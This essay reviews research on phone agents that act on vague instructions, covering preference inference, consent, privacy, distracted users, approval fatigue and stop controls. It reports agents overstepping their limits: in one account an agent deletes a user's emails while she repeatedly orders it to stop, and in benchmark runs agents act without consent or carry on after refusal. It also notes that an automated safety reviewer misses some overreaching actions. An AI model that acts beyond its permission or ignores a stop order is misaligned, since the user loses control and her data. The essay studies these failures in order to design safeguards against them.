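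### Good at the task, bad at the details

The test has 130 tasks with incomplete instructions, set on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. All of them come from one invented user, Jordan Avery, whose history contains 3,051 events, such as moving $300 into savings or receiving a message about a monthly brunch. The agent gets the whole history at the start of each task. It can also question a simulated user, who answers only what the agent asks. On average, a task leaves out about two details that the agent can infer from the history and one that it can learn only by asking.

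A task counts as complete only if the agent carries out every required operation and gets every personal detail right. Recall measures the share of ask-only details that the agent asks about, and precision measures the share of its requests that cover a new ask-only detail. If an agent booking the restaurant asks "which restaurant, and what time?" but doesn't ask for the number of guests, its recall and precision are both 50%.

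| Agent | Operations carried out | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Whole tasks completed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 36.2% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
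| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 31.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 30.0% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Even the best agent, Claude Opus 5, completed fewer than half of the tasks, although it carried out 91.6% of the required operations. For example, it would usually book a table, but often the wrong one. The user's history helped a good deal with details the agents could infer from it, but they did much worse on details they needed to ask about. Opus sent the user 35 messages per 100 tasks, and Gemini 3.7 Flash sent only eight.

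The agents phrased their questions clearly but had difficulty deciding when to ask them. One agent, asked to book a round trip for "a few days coming up", accepted the dates the app had already filled in. Another, asked to order a ride for the user "with friends", assumed a group of four at most and booked a car with one seat too few. In its written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking a question but then settled on a guess.

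Kimi K3 got 39.3% of the ask-only details right while asking about 15.9% of them, so some guesses were lucky. Guesses might succeed more often in real life, because the right answer in this test, as in AmbiBench, differed from the app's default wherever possible.

### Making the agent ask first

Ning and colleagues then required the agent to look for gaps in the instruction, check the history, and ask about anything still unclear before it started. Sonnet's recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. Its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, even though the researchers had told it not to add unnecessary questions to its list. Qwen3.8-27B's results changed in the same directions, though its precision fell less.

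Over the 130 tasks, Sonnet asked about 147 more questions and completed 19 more tasks, which is nearly eight extra questions for each extra success. If each question takes a minute of the user's time, the extra questions are worthwhile when a botched task would waste more than about eight minutes. A flight booked for the wrong dates could easily waste that much time, but a song played in the wrong app would not.

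People also differ in how many questions they will tolerate, and an agent could learn this from experience. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether agents remember how their user likes to be asked. Some of its simulated users want all the questions at once, while others want none and expect the agent to choose a sensible option from their records.

### More history, fewer useful questions

Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of inferable details right with no user history and 63% with the 50 events most relevant to the task. Giving it the full history brought no further gain.

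As the researchers supplied more history, the agent asked fewer needless questions, but its recall on details it could learn only by asking also fell, from 33.6% to 21.2%. This fits Su and Cardie's finding that models asked for clarification less often once they had relevant passages to read.

Ning and colleagues gave their agents the right records, but agents in real use also have to find them. In *Recall or Recheck?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 513 phone tasks in which some records had changed or disappeared since the agent's memory was formed. Most of the eight memory systems had stored over 90% of the old records that the tasks required, but even with the best systems, agents found only about half of them. One strong model, Qwen3.8-Max, completed 56.3% of tasks when it could search both its memory and the phone's current contents, 29.2% without the memory, and 18.1%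 without the phone search. An agent that remembers the walker's lunch should therefore still check her calendar, in case Sam has already moved it.

### Learning what someone usually does

In *Me-Agent*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that learns a user's habits from past use. It tries each of the user's earlier instructions more than once, and a model scores the attempts from screenshots. The agent compares the good attempts with the bad ones and writes itself short notes, for instance about which music app the user prefers. It also keeps a separate memory for each app, recording what the user tends to choose there.

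The researchers tested Me-Agent with instructions that left out the app ("Play Hey Jude") or both the app and the content ("Play my favorite song"). It chose the right app every time. It completed 80% of the tasks that left out only the app and 50% of those that left out both, while the better of two older agents completed 60% and 30%.

The researchers defined the right app as the one the user had used most, which makes the perfect score for choosing apps less impressive. In one of their sample notes, a user prefers QQ Music 75% of the time. An agent that always opened QQ Music for her would score 100% on the test, but if the 75% describes how often she chooses it, the agent would be wrong a quarter of the time in daily life.

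When an agent is 75% certain of what the user wants, guessing is better than asking only if a mistake would be less than four times as bad for the user as having to answer a question. Opening the wrong music app easily meets that condition, but paying from the wrong bank account probably doesn't.

The Me-Agent paper acknowledges that the agent ignores the user's location and mood, and that it may choose badly on days that differ from the user's usual pattern. This is a serious weakness for an agent that handles cancellations, since people cancel things when their plans have changed.

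### When the habit has changed

A history can mislead an agent even when every record in it is true. In one iPrefBench task, the user says "Start recording my usual morning workout." She used to run in the mornings, but for the past month she has cycled instead. The agent found her many earlier runs and started recording a run.

Ten iPrefBench tasks involve a changed habit like this one. In another 11, the instruction contradicts the habit, as when someone who normally takes the cheapest car asks for a premium one. In both groups, agents got fewer personal details right than overall, though they carried out the required operations about as well. Both groups are small, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

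In the 13 tasks where the user's usual choice was unavailable, agents reacted more sensibly. They asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual, presumably because a missing product is harder to overlook than a change of taste. Even then, one agent that couldn't reorder a cream-coloured tumbler bought a pink one without mentioning the colour, though the user would have accepted black.

Critics of inference worry that an agent will keep acting on a user's old habit and so never find out that it has changed. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) produced this failure in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*. Their agents fetched and put away objects for 40 simulated users, whose preferences later changed. One agent could ask questions before a task and remember the answers, but received no corrections afterwards. After the change it got 35.7% of new tasks right, compared with 44.8% for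 an agent with no memory. It had almost stopped asking questions because its outdated notes seemed to make them unnecessary.

The researchers propose letting the user correct the agent after it acts. An agent that could ask beforehand and learn from corrections got 68.8% right. They also prove that, in their simplified model, an agent that updates its memory after the first error makes at most about one mistake each time the user's preference changes, on instructions that seem clear to it. Without corrections, its mistakes keep accumulating as it does more tasks.

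Old memories were sometimes better than none. In a second test, on shopping, the agent with old memories and no corrections got 56.0% right after the change, compared with 27.0% for the agent with no memory. The remedy also depends on the user noticing and reporting each mistake, as the simulated users always did.

Google's Personal Intelligence feature lets Gemini draw on a person's email, photos and other Google data, and Google has published a list of ways its inferences can go wrong. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) warns that Gemini may take heavy metal tickets bought for a brother as a sign of the user's own taste, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. It may also treat a confirmation email as proof that someone attended an event, even if she later cancelled. Google says users can correct Gemini but acknowledges that corrections sometimes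 get lost, so someone who has said she doesn't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

An accurate memory of a user can also affect unrelated tasks. In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that giving agents memories of ordinary personal traits, such as impatience, led them to choose unsafe settings for tool calls in unrelated work. The average failure rate in these tests rose from 5.1% without memory to over 50% with it. An agent that remembers its user is always in a hurry might therefore skip precautions she would want it to take.

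### Acting, asking permission or staying silent

Knowing what someone usually does is different from having permission to do it for them. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both, using a simulated Android phone. It gave them activity logs for four invented people: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother.

In 86 tasks, the agent received a vague instruction such as "order lunch for me today". The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 44.2% of them. Of its 48 failures, 32 came from asking too little and only one from plainly mistaking a preference. One instruction was to remove the clothes the user didn't like from a shopping cart. The logs had no record of which clothes the user liked, but the agent kept browsing the cart instead of asking. Asking more often didn't guarantee success, since Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many questions as Claude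 and completed only about 30% of the tasks.

Another 64 tasks came with no instruction. The agent saw the time, the place and the person's past routines, and had to decide whether to act, ask for consent or do nothing. When someone arrives at the office, the right move might be to order coffee, offer to, or stay silent, depending on the person. Claude failed 20 of these tasks. In 12 it intervened when it shouldn't have, in four it did nothing when it should have acted, and in one it carried on after the user had refused.

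An assistant that remembers a user's history can still mistake its own suggestion for the user's permission. Suppose an assistant offers to turn down all future sales pitches, and the user changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should ask before declining it, because the user never agreed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired cases like this with others in which the user had said yes. Even with the full conversation history, four of the smaller current models handled both cases in a pair correctly only 3% to 14% of the time. Telling one model which proposals the user had accepted raised its score from 9% to 34%.

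Clark and Brennan would say that the offer never became common ground, because the user gave no sign of accepting it. A memory that stores only "declines sales pitches" omits that fact. The user may well dislike sales pitches, but that doesn't authorise anyone to reject them for her.

### Access to private records

An agent can learn a user's habits only by reading records of the user's life. In 26.9% of the iPrefBench tasks, the evidence for a preference was in a different app from the one the agent had to use. For example, the agent might need to read restaurant ratings in one app to make a booking in another. Limiting the agent to a single app would protect the user's privacy, but the agent would miss some of the user's preferences.

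A writer for Android Authority objects that an assistant's memory keeps growing, and wonders how anyone could go back years later and erase one thing from it. The writer would accept an assistant that knew all about work but not one that knew about family life, and this limit would also exclude the walker's lunch with a friend.

Defenders of inference have two replies. Wang and colleagues argue that Me-Agent avoids the privacy risks of training a model on personal data in the cloud, because it stores what it learns as notes and leaves the model unchanged. This only partly answers the concern, because the agent puts those notes into its prompts, and the models they tested it with, such as GPT-4o, run on their makers' servers. The second reply draws on the iPrefBench result that 50 relevant events were as useful as all 3,051. This suggests that a model may need to see very little of a user's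 history for any one task, although some program still has to search the full history to find the relevant events.

Google relies mainly on consent. The connections to personal apps are off by default, and the user chooses which to turn on. Venkatachary says that Gemini doesn't train directly on anyone's Gmail inbox or photo library, but that Google does train on prompts, responses, and the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" used to produce them. Part of an email could still end up in training data. Also, only the account holder gets to choose, so Sam has no say in whether an agent reads the messages he sent her.

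Users can also ask Gemini to redo an answer without personalisation. But Google notes that a chat held with Personal Intelligence off can still be saved and used to personalise a later one. To prevent that, users have to think about privacy before they start typing and open a temporary chat.

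## Whether a distracted user can answer, check or stop an agent

Questions, confirmations and undo all depend on the user's attention, and a user who is walking through a station looking for her platform may have little to spare.

### Talking to an assistant at the wheel

Some of the best measurements of divided attention come from drivers. For *The Smartphone and the Driver's Cognitive Workload*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2015) had people use Siri, Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana while driving a 2.7-mile loop of suburban streets. In one experiment, 31 drivers made calls and chose music. In another, 34 dictated text messages, such as one saying they were running late and asking the recipient to start dinner. A red light flashed at the edge of the driver's vision every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a switch on seeing it. Slow reactions and missed lights showed that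 the driver had little attention to spare.

For comparison, the drivers also did a deliberately hard task, checking sums while memorising a list of words. Dictating texts slowed their reactions about as much as the hard task did, whichever assistant they used. The walker's apology to Sam is a similar kind of text.

*Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) reported a larger test of the voice systems built into ten 2015 cars. It rated mental workload on a scale where 1 meant only driving and 5 meant the hard task. Across 257 drivers, calling people and tuning the radio by voice averaged 3.34, and the cars ranged from 2.37 to 4.57. Five days of practice at home helped, but tasks that were difficult on the first day were still fairly difficult on the last.

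Drivers also reacted more slowly than normal for up to 27 seconds after they had finished using the system. A question that takes five seconds to answer could therefore affect someone's attention for half a minute.

These systems are old, and their mistakes probably caused much of the effort. In earlier work by the same group, a simulated assistant that never misheard rated about 3 for effort, while Siri rated above 4. Siri responded differently to seemingly identical commands, and drivers had to start again if it got a message wrong.

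A newer test better reflects today's assistants. In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026), about two dozen people talked to Google's Gemini Live while driving on public roads in Maryland. They pressed a switch when they felt a vibration at the collarbone, instead of watching for a light.

| What the driver was doing | Signals missed |
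|---|---|
| Following directions on a screen | 28.7% |
| Talking on a hands-free phone | 43.1% |
| Asking Gemini one question | 44.5% |
| Having a longer conversation with Gemini | 43.0% |
| Doing the hard memory task | 52.3% |

Talking to Gemini was about as demanding as a phone call, and longer conversations didn't become more demanding as they went on. Monk and colleagues conclude that such assistants are safe enough to use in cars. They cite studies of everyday driving in which hands-free calls didn't raise the risk of a crash, perhaps because drivers slow down or stop talking when traffic gets difficult. Two of the five researchers work for Google.

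The same figures are less encouraging for an agent that needs a considered answer. Drivers talking to Gemini missed about 50% more signals than those who were only following directions. For a single question, the difference between Gemini and the hard task was not statistically significant. The drivers also chose their own topics, so none had to work out which of three Friday events an agent was asking about.

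A walker can stand still, and she is less likely than a driver to hurt anyone if her attention lapses. A lapse is more likely to make her answer the agent hastily or not at all.

### Asking a busy person

The driving studies don't compare ways of wording or timing an agent's questions, but they do suggest some.

In Strayer's earlier experiments, listening to messages was about as demanding as a phone call, and composing replies was more demanding. An agent should therefore ask questions that the user can answer without composing a reply. For example, a user who is walking can answer "Cancel lunch, the concert or both?" in one word, but would have to describe her plans to answer "What would you like me to cancel?"

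Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when Claude Code stopped work without being interrupted, it did so to offer the user a choice of approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13%. The users were mostly programmers, who presumably had time to read the options.

A list of options can mislead a hurried user if the right one is missing. If the walker had meant the budget review and it wasn't listed, she might tap "lunch" because she saw it first. The list therefore needs a "something else" button. The list also has to be short, especially when read aloud, because a listener has to remember each option while hearing the next.

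Whether an agent should ask a question aloud or on a screen depends on what the user is doing. *Assessing the visual and cognitive demands of in-vehicle information systems* describes an earlier experiment with two 2013 cars. Drivers looked away from the road less with voice controls than with touch controls, but rated the voice controls as more work. Watching the road matters more than saving effort, so a spoken question suits a driver better. A walker may do better with a written question, which stays on the screen until she has a moment to look. In the busiest parts of Helsinki, people attended to their phones for only a few seconds at a time, so the question and its options should take only a few seconds to read.

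The agent can also wait. A friend on the phone will usually wait while the driver deals with a junction, and an agent should do the same, without repeating the question or treating silence as a yes. Phones can often detect whether their owner is driving, walking or sitting still, so an agent could hold its question about Friday until the walker is on the train and has had half a minute to settle down.

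When Pu and colleagues told an agent that its user was busy, it asked fewer questions and did worse. If it could have saved its questions for later, it might have asked the same ones at a better time.

The agent needs to work out when an answer to its question would come too late. A question about Friday's lunch can wait an hour on Tuesday but not at noon on Friday. If the walker still hasn't replied by then, the agent should tell her that it hasn't cancelled anything, because she may otherwise assume that it has.

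While it waits, the agent can do the reversible parts of the task, such as drafting the apology and finding a free day next week. Reversible steps may make up most of what agents do. Anthropic had a model assess almost a million actions that agents took through its public service, and the model classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. But nearly half of the actions were software work, and an agent that handles somebody's social life sends messages much more often.

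### Careful checking

People can catch most errors if checking is their job. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 medical notes that 144 doctors at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software wrote the first version, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

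| Version | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 7.4 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors from 468 to 41, and the doctors then reduced it to 21. The doctors were checking their own words, as the walker would be, and they missed about half of the clinically significant errors that were left. These may have been the hardest to spot, since a professional had already missed them.

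One error got past both checks. A doctor prescribed the painkiller oxycodone every four hours "as needed", and the software dropped the last two words. The order still made sense without them, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put them back. A missing "don't" in an instruction to an agent is also hard to notice, because the instruction still makes sense without it.

The walker's message should be easier to check than a medical note because it is far shorter than the notes' average of about 500 words. But she has no transcriptionist, and she wants to put her phone away in ten seconds, while half of the doctors' reviews took more than 23 hours to come back.

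### Approving without reading

Requests for permission get much less scrutiny. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

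Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore tested whether people noticed a harmful one. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

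Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product, and the testers risked less than people working on their own projects. The walker would also find "Cancel lunch with Sam Reed?" easier to judge than a programmer's command. Even so, 13.6% is a very low rate for a clearly dangerous action. In the earlier example, a confirmation had to catch half the errors to be worth a minute of the user's time. Tapping "approve" without reading takes a second or two, but the walker still has to take out her phone.

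People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks about a whole task than about a single action. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Part of the difference must be because plans give people more to disagree with, but the result still supports showing the walker one summary instead of asking her to approve the cancellation and then the message.

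Experienced Claude Code users often stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that newer users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic suggests that they have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This may be a sensible way to supervise an agent from a desk, but it doesn't suit someone who is away from the screen and can't watch the agent work.

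### Letting software check first

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with "auto mode", in which a second model reviews each potentially harmful action and blocks it if it looks dangerous or goes beyond what the user asked for. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic made it the default for most individual Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, and announced in October that most Claude apps would follow.

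Terse instructions are a problem for this reviewer too. Anthropic describes a user who typed "cancel my job", meaning a computing task. The agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have been someone else's. Auto mode is supposed to block such guesses, and the walker's "sam" would call for the same caution.

But in a test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone too far, the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. The reviewer has to guess more about what a user has allowed when she says less.

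Automatic review leaves people with fewer requests to answer. Cursor says that with a similar reviewer on, users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. They might read each request more carefully as a result, since Anthropic's testers did best when they had seen few requests. This is worth testing on phones, where people have less patience for requests.

### Shorter replies by voice

A user who listens to an agent may also get less information to check. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave four assistants the same account, typed or spoken, of someone hurt in a fight. They collected 30 replies from each assistant in each form and counted how many told the person to get medical care.

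| Assistant | Typical length in text | Typical length by voice | Advised medical care in text | Advised medical care by voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 217 words | 76 words | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Gemini | 404 words | 44 words | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Grok | 388 words | 42 words | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| GPT | 118 words | 113 words | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

Three of the four models gave much shorter replies by voice. This makes sense, because Gemini's typical written reply would take nearly three minutes to hear at an ordinary speaking rate. But the spoken replies sometimes left out the most important advice. GPT left it out in nine cases, even though its spoken replies were almost as long as its written ones, so making spoken replies longer might not be enough to prevent this.

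The experiment used only one story, and the assistants gave advice without taking any action, so it doesn't show that a voice agent would leave Sam's surname out of a confirmation. Still, developers could avoid the risk by specifying what every spoken confirmation must contain. "Cancelling lunch with Sam Reed, Friday at one" takes about three seconds to say, and the agent could send the text of the apology to the phone so the walker can read it before it is sent.

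### Summer Yue's inbox

Even a user paying close attention may be unable to stop an agent from her phone. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini and instructed it by message. In February 2026, she wrote on X that it had deleted emails from her inbox while she was telling it to stop.

Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox, where it suggested emails to delete and waited for her approval. She then used it on her real inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The instruction she quoted was clear, though some web pages retell the story with a vague one.

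Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task fills that space, the software compresses the earlier material. She said her instruction to wait disappeared in the process, and the agent continued the job without that safeguard.

Willison (2026) reproduces the messages in Yue's screenshot. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and its commands included a note to keep going until it had cleared everything old. Yue ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and shut down the agent's processes there.

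Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, says it deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete Yue's emails. All these accounts rely on what Yue posted, and nobody seems to have checked independently that compaction was the cause. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success on the test inbox had made her overconfident.

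She wrote a clear instruction, noticed the problem quickly and objected in plain words, so her case is poor evidence about hurried instructions. It is much more useful for deciding where to keep a rule and how to build a stop command.

### Stopping an agent from a phone

Yue's first safeguard was a sentence in the conversation, so it worked only while the agent still had that sentence. A safer design would put the rule in the software that carries out the agent's commands. If the email program blocked every deletion until Yue tapped "approve", the emails would still be there even if the agent lost her instruction. Claude Code works partly like this, since its separate reviewer is set never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's private code to an outside service.

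Her second safeguard, telling the agent to stop, had a similar weakness. The agent has to read and interpret a chat message, so it might not see the message until it has finished a step, or might read it and carry on. Shutting down the process worked because it didn't depend on the agent reading or following a message.

A phone app could offer the same kind of control through a stop button that bypasses the conversation. Pressing it would end the task on whatever computer the agent was using, or cut off the agent's access to email and the calendar. The button would also have to stop agents that work in the background, such as Meta's Muse, because swiping the app away doesn't stop them.

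The button should show what the agent has already done, because stopping halfway can cause problems. If the walker stops her agent after it cancels the lunch but before it sends the apology, she needs to know that Sam hasn't been told.

A stop button is no help to someone who doesn't know that anything is wrong. Yue was watching her agent and still took several minutes to stop it. The walker may not look at her phone for half an hour. For repetitive work such as clearing an inbox, the software can limit the damage by making the agent pause after the first few actions. If Yue's email program had allowed ten deletions and then waited for her approval, she would have lost at most ten emails.
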